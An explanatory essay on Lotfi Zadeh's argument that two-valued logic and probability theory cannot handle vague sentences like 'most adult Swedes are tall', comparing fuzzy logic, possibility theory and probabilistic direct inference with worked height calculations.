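# "Most adult Swedes are tall": Zadeh's critique of two-valued logic and probability for imprecise commonsense reasoning

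## Background: vague words, two-valued logic, probability and fuzzy sets

"Most adult Swedes are tall" is the standard example in a dispute about imprecise language that has run since the 1980s. Lotfi Zadeh, an electrical engineer and computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, asked what the average height of Swedes is if most of them are tall. Someone who knew nothing about Sweden would probably raise their guess after hearing the sentence. But it contains no number, and deriving one requires an account of what "most" and "tall" mean. Zadeh held that neither two-valued logic nor standard probability theory can supply that account, and he offered his own theory, fuzzy logic, in which truth comes in degrees.

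"Most adult Swedes are tall" is a premise here, so it does not matter whether it is true of Sweden. Zadeh's own wording leaves out "adult". In *From Computing with Numbers to Computing with Words* (1999), he gives only the information that "most Swedes are tall" and asks for the average height. Adding "adult" only excludes children, who would lower the average. Zadeh set the same problem in an e-mail exchange with a correspondent who thought that Bayesian methods (which treat probabilities as degrees of belief) could handle partial truth, and asked for "concrete solutions rather than general statements".

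Zadeh was born in Baku, in Soviet Azerbaijan, in February 1921. His father was there as foreign correspondent for Iran's leading newspaper, according to the University of California Academic Senate's *Lotfi A. Zadeh*. Both parents were Iranian citizens, and the family later moved to Iran. There he attended an American Presbyterian missionary school and took a degree in electrical engineering at the University of Tehran in 1942, according to Times Higher Education's *Lotfi Zadeh, 1921-2017* (2017). He did graduate study at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and then at Columbia University. He was known for his work on control theory when he joined Berkeley in 1959. He died in September 2017.

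Zadeh later said he had noticed that system theory worked well on machines but badly on economies, organisms and other systems that nobody had built to a specification. By the early 1960s he was calling for a mathematics of "fuzzy or cloudy quantities". *Fuzzy Sets* (1965) supplied the basic definitions. Its intended applications were mainly pattern classification and information processing, and everyday words appeared mostly as examples. Zadeh turned to natural language later. In 1973 he introduced the linguistic variable, whose values are words instead of numbers, so that "age" might take the value "young". In 1978 he published PRUF, a formal language for representing the meaning of ordinary sentences, and then moved on to reasoning with whole sentences such as "Most adult Swedes are tall".

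### "Tall", "most" and the comparison class

"Tall" is a predicate, a word that applies or fails to apply to one person at a time. "Most" is a quantifier, which describes the share of one group that falls within another. Either word can be imprecise without the other. In one of Zadeh's examples, most of the balls in a box are black. Black balls are easy to tell from white ones, so only the share is inexact. In another, most of the balls are large, so it is also unclear which balls to count. Counting tall Swedes likewise requires a way to treat people who are neither clearly tall nor clearly not. Zadeh's sigma-count includes each of them by the degree to which they are tall.

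Imprecise words and missing information are separate obstacles, and the Swedes problem has both. "Exactly 60 percent of adult Swedes are at least 175 cm in height" has no vague words, but it still doesn't determine the average height because it omits how far above or below 175 cm each person is.

"Tall" also needs a comparison class, the group against which a speaker judges height. The Local's news article *Swedes are growing taller, but will they catch up to Scandi neighbours?* reports that Swedes born in 1956 average 180.1 cm for men and 166.1 cm for women. A woman of 175 cm from that group is nearly nine centimetres taller than the average woman and about five centimetres shorter than the average man. She is tall for a Swedish woman, on the short side compared with Swedish men, and somewhere around the middle or a little above it among all adults. "Most adult Swedes are tall" does not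 specify the comparison class, which might be adults in general or even the people of some other country.

Choosing a comparison class does not make "tall" precise. Even if everybody agrees to compare men only with men, competent speakers will hesitate or disagree about whether some men are tall.

### Two-valued logic and the sorites paradox

Classical logic rests on bivalence, the principle that every statement is either true or false. So "this person is tall or not tall" is always true, and "this person is tall and not tall" is always false. Zadeh (2002), in *Probability Theory and Fuzzy Logic*, applies the same idea to concepts. A concept is bivalent if each object in its domain either is an instance of it or is not, with no partial truth allowed. "Prime" is bivalent because every whole number either is prime or is not, however long it takes to find out. Such precision is rare outside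 technical vocabularies, and Mahtani (2018), in *Vagueness*, suggests looking for it in the languages of logic and mathematics.

"Tall" seems to behave differently. Philosophers usually define a vague predicate as one that has borderline cases, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a man of 1.8 metres, who is neither clearly tall nor clearly not tall. He is a borderline case because no further investigation would settle whether he is tall. We already know his height to the centimetre, and neither measuring it more precisely nor studying the word "tall" more closely would help. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Vagueness* uses the same height and adds that borderline cases show up in behaviour, as competing verdicts and ambivalent judgments.

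Vague predicates give rise to the sorites paradox, from the Greek word for a heap. Bell, in *The Paradox of the Heap*, follows tradition in crediting it to Eubulides of Miletus, an ancient Greek philosopher. Take one grain from a heap of sand, and it seems that a heap remains. Repeat this often enough and a single grain remains, which by the same reasoning is still a heap. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* sets the argument out as a chain of conditionals, and the chain is easy to build for height:

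1. A person of 185 cm is tall.
2. If a person of 185 cm is tall, then so is a person of 184.9 cm.
3. If a person of 184.9 cm is tall, then so is a person of 184.8 cm.
4. And so on, one millimetre at a time, down to 165 cm.

The first premise and the first conditional imply that a person of 184.9 cm is tall. That result and the next conditional imply the same for 184.8 cm. After 200 such steps, we conclude that a person of 165 cm is tall. Each step uses only modus ponens, the rule that lets us infer "B" from "A" and "if A then B". Each conditional also looks hard to deny, since nobody can see a difference of one millimetre across a room. Yet with more steps, the same reasoning would lead us to conclude that a person of 120 cm is tall.

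Under bivalence, anyone who accepts the starting point and rejects the end must hold that at least one of the conditionals is false. Somewhere in the series, then, one person is tall and another, one millimetre shorter, is not. On the epistemic theory of vagueness, this sharp boundary exists but nobody can know where it lies. Supervaluationism, another of the main theories that Mahtani lists, counts a sentence as true if it is true on every acceptable way of drawing the boundary. Degree theories, which include fuzzy logic, give up bivalence and let statements be partly true.

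### Probability and its events

Probability theory starts from a set of possible outcomes, exactly one of which occurs. If we pick one adult Swede at random, each adult Swede is a possible outcome. An event is a set of outcomes, so "the person is at least 180 cm" is the set of all adult Swedes at least that tall. The event happens if the person picked is in the set, and otherwise it does not.

The standard axioms of probability, which the Russian mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov published in 1933, set three conditions on the probabilities of events. No event has a probability below 0. The probability that some outcome occurs is 1. If no two events on a list can happen together, the probability that one of them happens is the sum of their probabilities. It follows that the probabilities of an event happening and not happening add up to 1.

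People disagree about whether probabilities are long-run frequencies or, as Bayesians hold, degrees of belief. On both readings, the uncertainty is about whether an event happens, and the event either happens or does not. A probability of 0.7 that the person picked is at least 180 cm tall describes uncertainty about whether they reach that height, not the degree to which they reach it. Measuring them would show which side of the 180 cm boundary they fall on. "The person is tall" has no such boundary, so the axioms of probability cover it only once somebody has defined it as a yes-or-no event. Zadeh argued that, because of this requirement, standard probability theory cannot operate on information stated in ordinary words.

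### Fuzzy sets and their rules

Zadeh's 1965 paper begins with classes that have no exact test for membership. The class of animals clearly includes dogs and excludes rocks, but Zadeh calls the status of starfish and bacteria ambiguous. "The class of tall men" is another example. These classes are not sets in the usual mathematical sense, because an ordinary set either contains a given thing or does not.

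A fuzzy set relaxes that requirement. Its membership function gives each object a membership grade from 0 to 1. The nearer the grade is to 1, the more fully the object belongs. Zadeh's example is the fuzzy set of numbers much greater than 1, in which he gives 5 a grade of 0.01, 10 a grade of 0.2, 100 a grade of 0.95 and 500 a grade of 1. He calls such a description precise, "albeit subjective". The grades are exact numbers, but someone has to choose them. An ordinary set is the special case in which every grade is either 0 or 1.

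Three rules cover "not", "and" and "or". If an object has grade *a* in the fuzzy set A and grade *b* in the fuzzy set B, then

- its grade in "not A" is 1 − *a*;
- its grade in "A and B" is the smaller of *a* and *b* (the min rule);
- its grade in "A or B" is the larger of *a* and *b* (the max rule).

Suppose Anna is tall to degree 0.75 and rich to degree 0.4. Then she is "not tall" to degree 0.25, "tall and rich" to degree 0.4, and "tall or rich" to degree 0.75.

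The reason for using min and max is that they preserve a property of ordinary intersection and union. Zadeh counts one fuzzy set as contained in another if no object has a higher grade in the first than in the second. Under that definition, the max rule gives the smallest fuzzy set that contains both A and B, and the min rule gives the largest one contained in both. The paper also defines other operations, including an algebraic product that multiplies the grades, which would make Anna tall and rich to degree 0.3. The product and the min rule agree when all grades are 0 or 1, so agreement with ordinary set theory is not enough to choose between them.

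Many familiar laws still hold. For example, "not (A or B)" has the same grades as "not A and not B". But Anna is "tall or not tall" only to degree 0.75, the larger of 0.75 and 0.25, and "tall and not tall" to degree 0.25. In classical logic, these degrees would be 1 and 0 for everyone.

One gets a fuzzy logic from fuzzy sets by reading the grades as degrees of truth, a step Zadeh mentions in a 1965 footnote. "Anna is tall" is then true to degree 0.75. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fuzzy Logic* (2016) describes fuzzy logic as a family of many-valued logics that are truth-functional, meaning that the degree of a compound statement depends only on the degrees of its parts. Probability is not truth-functional. When someone tosses a fair coin, heads and tails each have probability 0.5, and the probability of both together is 0. Heads and "not tails" also have probability 0.5 each,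 but the probability of both together is 0.5. The separate probabilities therefore do not determine the joint one, whereas the result of the min rule depends only on the two grades. Zadeh insisted from the start that grades are not probabilities. He wrote that the notion of a fuzzy set is "completely nonstatistical in nature", since the imprecision it deals with comes from the lack of a sharp criterion for membership and has nothing to do with random variables.

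### The two standard curves

A fuzzy quantifier such as "most" is also a fuzzy set, whose members are proportions. For example, 0.9 might belong to it fully and 0.6 only in part. Different methods can then be compared on the Swedes problem if they all use the same membership curve for "tall" and the same one for "most".

Let the grade of "tall" be 0 for heights up to 165 cm, 1 for heights of 185 cm or more, and (*h* − 165)/20 for a height of *h* cm in between. Let the grade of "most" be 0 for proportions up to 0.5, 1 for proportions of 0.8 or more, and (*p* − 0.5)/0.3 for a proportion *p* in between.

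| Height | Grade of "tall" | Proportion | Grade of "most" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 165 cm | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 170 cm | 0.25 | 0.575 | 0.25 |
| 175 cm | 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.5 |
| 180 cm | 0.75 | 0.725 | 0.75 |
| 185 cm | 1 | 0.8 | 1 |

"Tall" here means tall compared with all adults, men and women together. An average woman born in 1956, at 166.1 cm, gets a grade of about 0.06, and an average man born the same year, at 180.1 cm, gets about 0.76. A curve for men alone would have to start and end at greater heights, and one for women alone at smaller heights. In the sorites series from 185 cm down to 165 cm, each millimetre lowers the grade by 0.005, so the grade falls from 1 to 0 over the 200 steps without a jump.

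On the curve for "most", a bare majority of 0.51 counts as "most" only to degree 0.03. Someone who takes "most" to mean "more than half" would draw a curve that jumps from 0 to 1 just above 0.5. Zadeh also uses a straight-line rise, giving "most" a trapezoidal curve for simplicity. The figures here are a convention chosen for easy arithmetic, and moving either curve would change the numerical answers that depend on it.

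## Zadeh's argument that logic and probability fall short

Zadeh first objected that probability lacked the means to express ordinary sentences, and about seventeen years later he objected to its foundations. He made the first objection in *Is Probability Theory Sufficient for Dealing with Uncertainty in AI* (Zadeh, 1985), a conference paper subtitled "A Negative View". At the time, researchers building expert systems, programs meant to reproduce a specialist's judgment, disagreed about how such programs should handle uncertainty. Zadeh argued that probability lacked "expressiveness". His example was the sentence "it is very likely that Mary is young", in which both "likely" and "young" are imprecise. He asked how conventional probability could represent this sentence, and how anyone could infer from it the likelihood that Mary is not very young.

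Zadeh was more conciliatory in the mid-1990s. In his Korzybski Memorial Lecture of November 1994, he listed probability theory among the methods that "need an infusion of fuzzy concepts and techniques", and in the title of a 1995 *Technometrics* article he called probability theory and fuzzy logic "complementary rather than competitive". But in the lecture's abstract he had already described fuzzy logic as "in a sense" a generalization of probability theory, which is a stronger claim than calling the two complementary. In *Toward a Perception-Based Theory of Probabilistic Reasoning* (2000), he then proposed a generalized probability theory that could work with perception-based information, his term for information stated in ordinary words.

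In a note of December 2002, Zadeh argued that probability theory should be based on fuzzy logic instead of two-valued logic, and he expected to sound like "a voice in the wilderness". His 2004 article in the *Journal of the American Statistical Association* had "a radical view" in its title. In July 2004, he proposed a unified theory of uncertainty at a conference in Perugia. His abstract, which the blog post *A Unified Theory of Uncertainty?* (2004) reproduces, starts from the idea that almost everything in human cognition is a matter of degree.

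The break was smaller than the word "radical" suggests. The 2002 note still counts Zadeh among those who think the theories complementary, and under his proposal standard probability survives as a special case. He planned the generalization in three stages:

1. Probabilities, events and relations may be fuzzy, so that an event can have a "very high" probability.
2. They may also be granular, meaning that values come in clumps. Someone might know a function only through rules such as "if X is small then Y is large".
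3. The theory gains a way to translate ordinary sentences into constraints that it can compute with.

Zadeh denied opposing probability. His first published paper, in 1949, applied a probability criterion to the design of servomechanisms, and another, a year later, extended Norbert Wiener's theory of prediction. In the 2002 note, he credited probability theory with "brilliant successes". In a message to Kathryn Laskey, a defender of probability who had argued with him on a mailing list, Zadeh called his critique constructive and admitted that his was an "overwhelmingly minority view".

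In the 2002 note, Zadeh argues that probability theory's definitions are brittle, that the theory cannot draw conclusions about a single case from a frequency, and that it cannot operate on information given in words.

### Brittle definitions

Two events are independent if the probability that both happen equals the product of their separate probabilities. Zadeh supposes that this equality holds only to within a small amount, epsilon, and asks at what point the events stop being independent as epsilon grows. He concludes that independence is a matter of degree, and thinks the same of stationarity (a process keeping the same statistical behaviour over time), normality (following the bell curve) and almost every other concept in probability theory.

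The definition does settle Zadeh's question, because any deviation makes the events dependent. He ties his criticism to the sorites paradox, but that paradox needs conditionals that are hard to deny, like the ones about a millimetre of height. A mathematician has no similar reason to accept that if two events with no deviation are independent, then so are two events with a tiny deviation, and the definition makes that conditional false. Zadeh could still object that the sharp answer is of little use, since measured frequencies hardly ever satisfy the equation exactly.

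However, even with a sharp definition of independence, we can measure how far two events are from it. Suppose that A and B each have probability 0.5 and that their joint probability is 0.26, where independence requires 0.25. The deviation is 0.01. Learning that A has happened raises the probability of B from 0.5 to 0.52, and the correlation is 0.04 on a scale from −1 to 1. Each of these numbers measures how nearly independent the events are without using partial truth.

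A fuzzy concept of independence would need a measure like this anyway, because someone has to choose the curve that turns deviations into membership grades. The right curve would depend on the purpose. For a single pair of events, a probability of 0.52 instead of 0.5 may hardly matter. But if the first of 100 events has probability 0.5, and each later one has probability 0.52 given that all the earlier ones have happened, the probability that all 100 happen is about 49 times what independence would give.

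In *From Statistical Knowledge Bases to Degrees of Belief*, Bacchus, Halpern and colleagues (1996) found that one of their own definitions was brittle and repaired it within two-valued logic. Taken literally, "80% of patients with jaundice have hepatitis" implies that the number of patients with jaundice is a multiple of five. They therefore read it as "approximately 80%", or within some tolerance of 0.8. With a fixed tolerance, the statement is either true or false. Zadeh could reply that any fixed tolerance creates a new sharp boundary, whereas "nearly independent" has none in ordinary speech. That seems right, but it concerns an English phrase and leaves the mathematical definition of independence intact.

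### The professor without a probability

If 99% of professors have a PhD and Robert is a professor, then according to Zadeh, standard probability theory implies only that the probability that Robert has a PhD is between 0 and 1. He calls this the dilemma of "it is possible but not probable". If every professor had a PhD, Robert would certainly have one. But if even one professor in a million lacked a PhD, that would no longer be certain, and the axioms would not determine any other probability.

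Zadeh is right that the axioms of probability alone don't take us from 99% of professors having PhDs to a 0.99 probability that Robert has one. The 99% is a proportion of a group, while the probability is a degree of belief about one man. Bacchus and colleagues agree that the only necessary connection between proportions and degrees of belief is that both obey the axioms. Someone who knew the 99% figure could assign 0.2 to Robert's having a PhD without breaking any of them. Getting 0.99 requires another premise, such as that Robert is equally likely to be any of the professors. If there are 1,000 professors and 990 have PhDs, the probability is then 990/1,000.

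Philosophers call this step from a frequency to a single case direct inference. Bacchus and colleagues trace it to Hans Reichenbach, who proposed choosing a reference class, a group that includes the individual and for which we have statistics. The frequency in that group becomes our degree of belief. But Robert belongs to many groups. If he teaches sculpture, the share of PhDs among professors of sculpture may be far from 99%. Choosing among such groups is the reference-class problem. Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class for which suitable statistics exist.

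This advice works in simple cases but fails in others. In one example from Bacchus and colleagues, 15% of people with high cholesterol and 9% of heavy smokers get heart disease. Fred belongs to both groups, and neither group contains the other. Henry Kyburg's system, a later development of Reichenbach's approach, then yields the whole interval from 0 to 1, the answer Zadeh complained about. In another example, Eric has jaundice, and 80% of patients with jaundice have hepatitis. But Eric also belongs to a narrower, artificial class made up of himself and every jaundiced patient without hepatitis. Almost nobody in this class has hepatitis.

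Bacchus and colleagues offer a method that does not use reference classes. They consider every possible world, meaning every way the relevant properties and relations could be distributed over a population of a given size, and treat all these worlds as equally likely. They then discard the worlds that conflict with what is known. The degree of belief in a statement is the share of the remaining worlds in which it is true, in the limit as the population grows very large and the tolerances then shrink to zero. They prove that if all we know about Eric himself is that he has jaundice, his probability of hepatitis is 0.8. Under the corresponding condition on what we know about Robert, his probability of having a PhD is 0.99. The method's drawback is that its assumption of equally likely worlds is not one of the axioms and leads to paradoxes when there are infinitely many possibilities.

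So the gap is real, but Zadeh's claim that two-valued logic causes it is doubtful, because his example treats "professor", "PhD" and "99%" as exact. We would learn nothing more about Robert by allowing degrees of truth, and a fuzzy theory would need its own rule for drawing conclusions about him from facts about professors in general.

Zadeh's general statement of the problem also seems to contain a slip. He supposes that the overlap of A and B is nearly as large as B itself, where size is Lebesgue measure, the mathematical generalization of length and area. He then writes that the probability of B given A can only be placed between 0 and 1. The condition matches his example if B is the professors and A is the people with PhDs, since nearly all professors have PhDs. But the probability of B given A is then the probability that a person with a PhD is a professor, while his question about Robert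 asked for the probability that a professor has a PhD. The frequency of PhDs among professors indeed does not determine the probability of B given A. If 990 professors have PhDs, that probability is 0.99 when 1,000 people in all have PhDs, and 0.0099 when 100,000 do. Swapping the labels doesn't help, because the condition would then be that nearly all people with PhDs are professors.

The argument is still sound once the letters are corrected. Even if A covers 99% of B by size, the probability of A given B can be close to 0, because nearly all of B's probability may lie in the remaining 1%. This is the same gap between frequency and belief as before, and it disappears under the premise that Robert is equally likely to be any of the professors.

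### Information given in words

Zadeh considers this charge the most important. He begins by observing that people park cars, play tennis and summarize stories without measuring or calculating anything. They rely on perceptions, which are imprecise because the senses and the brain can resolve and store only limited detail. He says that a natural language is basically a system for describing perceptions, so its sentences are imprecise too. In "Eva is young", for example, "young" has no sharp boundary and groups many ages together. He argues that methods based on two-valued logic cannot represent the meaning of such sentences, so probability theory has no representation of them to compute with.

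Zadeh set out many test cases in *A Challenge to Bayesians*, a message to a mailing list, including when Robert gets home from work and the contents of a box of mostly large balls. In one of the less convincing cases, a hotel guest asks how long the drive to the airport takes and the concierge answers "About 20-25 minutes". Zadeh writes that probability theory cannot handle the question because the answer rests on perception. But a statistician could treat the answer as evidence and put a probability distribution on the driving time. She would have to judge how much leeway "about" allows, and the axioms of probability would not help her do that.

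Laskey (2001), in *Definition of a Bayesian Network*, conceded part of Zadeh's argument. She agreed that probabilities apply to ordinary sets, and so not to events that fail the "clarity test", which asks whether someone who knew all the facts could say if the event had happened. But she thought imprecise probabilities could be handled with intervals or with probabilities of probabilities. She also objected to the name "perception-based information", because a sentence about when Robert gets home results from a great deal of mental processing. She would reserve the term for something like nerve impulses or pixel intensities. Her main objection was to the claim that generalizing probability was "necessary". To establish that, she argued, Zadeh had to show that ordinary probability and decision theory could not handle his problems, and she believed he had come "nowhere near doing this".

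Zadeh later told Laskey that perceptions of likelihood are imprecise, whereas subjective probability theory treats probabilities as crisply defined. If the size of a coloured wedge on a spinner represented the probability that tomorrow will be warm, he wrote, the wedge matching his own sense of that probability would have fuzzy edges. The same objection would apply to Laskey's intervals, since nobody who says "quite likely" has sharp endpoints in mind. But a fuzzy wedge has a similar problem, because it needs an exact membership curve, which people don't have in mind either.

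Taken literally, Zadeh's charge is true, but it does not prove much. The axioms of probability do not define words such as "young," but neither do the rules for fuzzy sets, which require someone to specify a membership curve for each word. A fair comparison would pair both probability and fuzzy logic with a theory of what words mean. Zadeh needs the stronger claim that probability would fail with any such theory, and his examples alone do not establish it.

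### Truth, likelihood and possibility

The third charge rests on Zadeh's more general argument that ordinary sentences can involve partial truth, partial likelihood and partial possibility, while probability theory covers only likelihood. He called probability theory one-dimensional and natural language three-dimensional.

To separate truth from likelihood, Zadeh imagines that he knows a man called Robert very well and is asked to rate Robert's honesty on a scale from 0 to 1. He answers "about 0.9", meaning that Robert is mostly honest, and he is not uncertain about this. He then imagines that he hardly knows Robert and is asked how likely it is that Robert is honest, with honesty as a yes-or-no matter. He may again answer "about 0.9", but here the number expresses his uncertainty.

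If Zadeh learned everything about the Robert he hardly knows, the likelihood would move to 0 or 1, while the rating of the man he knows well would stay near 0.9. Some defenders of probability accept this distinction. *Uncertain Reasoning Using Maximum Entropy Inference*, a paper posted online in 2013, defends the axioms of probability by arguing that anyone whose beliefs violate them can be led into a set of bets that is sure to lose. But it also separates uncertainty about whether a proposition is true from vagueness in the proposition itself, and allows that fuzzy logic may suit vagueness.

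The example leaves open whether the rating is a degree of truth. Zadeh compares it to survey forms that ask customers to rate the quality of service, but it is not obvious that a customer who gives four stars out of five thinks "the service was good" is 80% true. Ordinary probability can also handle ratings. Someone who is unsure how honest Robert is can assign probabilities to the possible ratings, as they would to his possible heights.

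Zadeh (1978), in *Fuzzy Sets as a Basis for a Theory of Possibility*, illustrated possibility with the statement "Hans ate X eggs for breakfast". The possibility of a number is how easily Hans can eat that many eggs, and its probability is how likely he is to eat that many.

| Eggs | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possibility | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
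| Probability | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Hans could easily eat three eggs but probably won't, so high possibility does not imply high probability. The probability that he eats two or three eggs is the sum of the separate probabilities, 0.8 + 0.1 = 0.9. The possibility of a group of outcomes is instead the highest possibility of any outcome in it, which is 0.8 for "five or more" eggs. Zadeh does connect the two measures loosely, in that an impossible event must also be improbable.

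The example shows that what Hans can do differs from what he is likely to do. It is less clear whether probability fails to capture what he can do. The probability that Hans would finish a given number of eggs if somebody paid him to try would presumably fall as the number rose, much as the possibilities do. Zadeh also never fixed the scale of ease. When he retold the story years later, five eggs had a possibility of about 0.3.

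"Ease" also covers two different things. In the same 1978 paper, an age of 28 belongs to "young" to degree 0.7, so once we hear that John is young, the possibility that he is 28 is 0.7. This number measures how well an age fits a word, not what John can do, and Zadeh acknowledged that "ease" has only a "figurative" meaning in this case. That makes possibility here close to the partial truth of "a person of 28 is young". If so, the example of Hans's breakfast gives little support to counting possibility as a third dimension of language.

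### Counting the tall people in a room

Zadeh's other supporting argument is about counting. In his example, someone in a room asks how many tall men are in it, where tallness is a matter of degree. Everyone is in plain view, so nothing is random or uncertain. Zadeh asked his correspondents to find this problem discussed in any standard probability text. He argued that without a way to count the members of a fuzzy set, nobody can say what "most Swedes are tall" means.

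Zadeh's sigma-count adds up the grades. If the grade of "tall" rises in a straight line from 0 at 165 cm to 1 at 185 cm, four people of 170, 175, 180 and 185 cm have grades of 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, which makes 2.5 tall people. Probability can produce the same figure, although standard probability texts lack such a count. Suppose each grade is the probability that a speaker would call that person tall. The expected number of people the speaker calls tall is then also 2.5, because expected values add.

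## How fuzzy logic computes with "most Swedes are tall"

A sigma-count lets us use everyone's height to calculate how true it is that most Swedes are tall. Zadeh asks for the average height of Swedes when we know only that most of them are tall, so we have to run the same formula backwards to find which averages fit the sentence. The answer depends on an assumption that the sentence doesn't contain.

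### From heights to a degree of truth

Take ten Swedes and grade them on the standard curve for "tall", which runs from 165 to 185 cm.

| Height (cm) | 168 | 172 | 175 | 178 | 180 | 182 | 184 | 186 | 188 | 190 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grade of "tall" | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The grades add up to 7.2, so the group of 10 contains 7.2 tall people, a proportion of 0.72. Zadeh called such a proportion a relative sigma-count in *A Computational Theory of Dispositions* (1984). On the standard curve for "most", 0.72 has a grade of (0.72 − 0.5)/0.3, or about 0.73, so "Most of these Swedes are tall" is true to degree 0.73.

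Two-valued logic needs a cut-off for "tall" and another for "most". If "tall" means at least 180 cm and "most" means more than half, six of the ten are tall and the sentence is true. If "tall" means at least 183 cm, only four are tall and the sentence is false, but nobody can say exactly where the boundary lies.

Such changes also affect the fuzzy calculation. If we move the whole curve for "tall" up by three centimetres, so that it runs from 168 to 188 cm, the sigma-count falls to 6.05 and the degree of truth to 0.35. That is a large drop, but it happens a little with each millimetre, whereas the two-valued verdict changes all at once. Whether gradual change is useful depends on what the answer is for. Someone deciding whether to order longer beds for these ten people would still need to pick a degree of truth at which to act.

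### Picking a Swede at random

The figure of 0.72 can also be read as the probability that a randomly picked Swede from the group is tall. In 1968, Zadeh defined the probability of a fuzzy event, such as "the person picked is tall", as the average of the outcomes' grades, weighted by their probabilities. Each of the ten Swedes has probability 1/10 of being picked, so the probability of picking a tall one is the sum of the grades divided by ten, which is the same as the relative sigma-count.

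Zadeh used this agreement to argue from "most balls in the box are large" to a conclusion about a single draw. The probability of drawing a large ball equals the proportion of large balls, which is "most", so the probability is also "most". This probability is fuzzy because "most" fits some proportions better than others.

The definition uses only the average from probability theory. A statistician would call it the expected value of the grade, and could compute it without giving up two-valued logic. The new step is to call this average the probability that the person is tall, although no yes-or-no event has that probability.

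### The extension principle

Zadeh used the extension principle to calculate quantities that depend on "most". It gives each possible answer the highest degree of any situation that would produce it. One of his examples is a bet on a box in which most of the balls are black. Suppose the player wins one dollar if a randomly drawn ball is black and loses two dollars if it is white. If the proportion of black balls is *p*, the expected gain in dollars is *p* − 2(1 − *p*), or 3*p* − 2.

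Each expected gain comes from exactly one proportion, so it has the same grade as that proportion. A proportion of 0.5 has grade 0 and gives an expected loss of 50 cents. A proportion of 0.8 has grade 1 and gives an expected gain of 40 cents. Breaking even requires a proportion of 2/3, which has a grade of about 0.56. The result is a possibility distribution over expected gains that rises from 0 at a loss of 50 cents to 1 at a gain of 40 cents, then stays at 1 up to a gain of a dollar.

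Zadeh conceded that when the expected gain could be positive or negative, no uncontroversial rule determines whether the player should take the bet.

Many different populations can have the same average height. An average of 175 cm could come from a population in which everybody is 175 cm, or from one that is half 160 cm and half 190 cm. The sentence "most Swedes are tall" fits some of these populations better than others, and for each average, the extension principle keeps only the best fit.

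### From the sentence to an average height

Zadeh stated the Swedes problem as a maximization. For *n* Swedes with heights *h*₁ to *h*ₙ, the possibility of an average *v* is the largest value of

most( (tall(*h*₁) + … + tall(*h*ₙ)) / *n* )

over all lists of heights for which (*h*₁ + … + *h*ₙ)/*n* = *v*. Here "tall" and "most" stand for the two membership curves. He left the problem in this form, and suggested that neural networks or evolutionary computing might find approximate solutions to problems of this kind. With straight-line curves and a large population, though, we can solve it exactly by hand.

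Suppose that all heights lie between 150 and 200 cm. To make the sentence as true as possible at a given average height, we want the highest proportion of tall people that the average allows. Anyone between 150 and 165 cm has grade 0, so setting their height to 150 cm leaves the proportion unchanged and allows others to be taller. Nobody needs to be taller than 185 cm, where the grade is already 1. Mixing people at 150 and 185 cm also gives a higher proportion than using heights in between. If everyone is 175 cm, the proportion of tall people is 0.5, but a mixture with the same average has a proportion of 25/35, or about 0.71.

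So for averages up to 185 cm, the best population contains only people of 150 cm and people of 185 cm. If a share *s* of them are 185 cm, the average is 150 + 35*s* cm and the proportion of tall people is *s*. The grade of "most" is 0 until *s* passes 0.5, at an average of 167.5 cm, and reaches 1 when *s* is 0.8, at an average of 178 cm. Between these two values, an average of *v* cm has possibility (*v* − 167.5)/10.5, which is 0.24 for 170 cm and 0.71 for 175 cm.

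The possibility stays at 1 from 178 cm to 200 cm. The curve for "tall" does not drop as height increases, and the curve for "most" includes "all", so a country where everybody is 200 cm tall fits the sentence perfectly.

This answer is correct. Before hearing the sentence, we could not exclude any average from 150 to 200 cm, and now we can exclude those up to 167.5 cm. But a person asked to guess the average would hardly answer this way. The answer makes an average of 199 cm as possible as one of 180 cm, and it gives no best estimate. The maximum-entropy rule that Bayesians apply to the same problem does give one.

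An average height can have a high possibility even if "most are tall" is only partly true of a particular group with that average. The ten Swedes above average 180.3 cm, which has a possibility of 1, although "most are tall" is true of them only to degree 0.73. Under the principle, that possibility comes from a better-fitting group with the same average, such as eight people of about 188 cm and two of 150 cm.

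### The lower limit on height

The lower limit of 150 cm was an assumption. Neither "most Swedes are tall" nor Zadeh's statement of the problem includes a limit on height, yet moving this one changes the answer a good deal.

| Shortest height allowed | Possibility starts to rise at | Possibility reaches 1 at |
|---|---|---|
| 0 cm | 92.5 cm | 148 cm |
| 100 cm | 142.5 cm | 168 cm |
| 150 cm | 167.5 cm | 178 cm |
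| 165 cm | 175 cm | 181 cm |

With a lower height limit of 100 cm, an average of 168 cm has possibility 1, because 80 percent of Swedes might be 185 cm tall and the rest 100 cm. With a lower limit of 150 cm, the same average has a possibility of only 0.05. Raising the upper limit only widens the range of averages with possibility 1.

No country has a fifth of its adults at 100 cm. We know this because we know roughly how human heights are distributed, but the premise doesn't include that information. The calculation treats each height as either allowed or not, and any number of people can have an allowed height. A single 100 cm adult in Sweden would be a reason to lower the limit, and the lower limit would admit populations with millions of such adults.

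Zadeh could reply that his method accepts as many premises as we like. We could add that very few adults are under 150 cm, or that heights follow a bell curve. Suppose the curve has a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of 6.8 cm. The possibility of an average height then rises from 0 at 175 cm to 1 at about 182.7 cm, and the lower limit hardly matters any more. Every average above 182.7 cm remains fully possible, so the extra premise repairs only the lower end. I think this reply successfully defends the formalism, but it also means that much of the answer comes from what we know about heights and not from the meaning of "most" and "tall".

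### Real Swedish heights

The Local puts the average height of Swedes born in 1990 at 181.7 cm for men and 168.3 cm for women. *Early life growth is related to pubertal growth and adult height* gives a standard deviation of about 6.8 cm for fathers in a Gothenburg growth study, which we use for men. For women, we substitute a Swiss figure of about 6.4 cm from *Body height among adult male and female Swiss Health Survey participants*. The results below also assume that heights follow a bell curve within each sex and that there are as many women as men.

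| Group | Curve for "tall" | Proportion tall | Truth of "most are tall" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swedish men | 165–185 cm (all adults) | 0.77 | 0.89 |
| Swedish women | 165–185 cm (all adults) | 0.23 | 0 |
| Both sexes | 165–185 cm (all adults) | 0.497 | 0 |
| Swedish men | 171.7–191.7 cm (Swedish men) | 0.5 | 0 |
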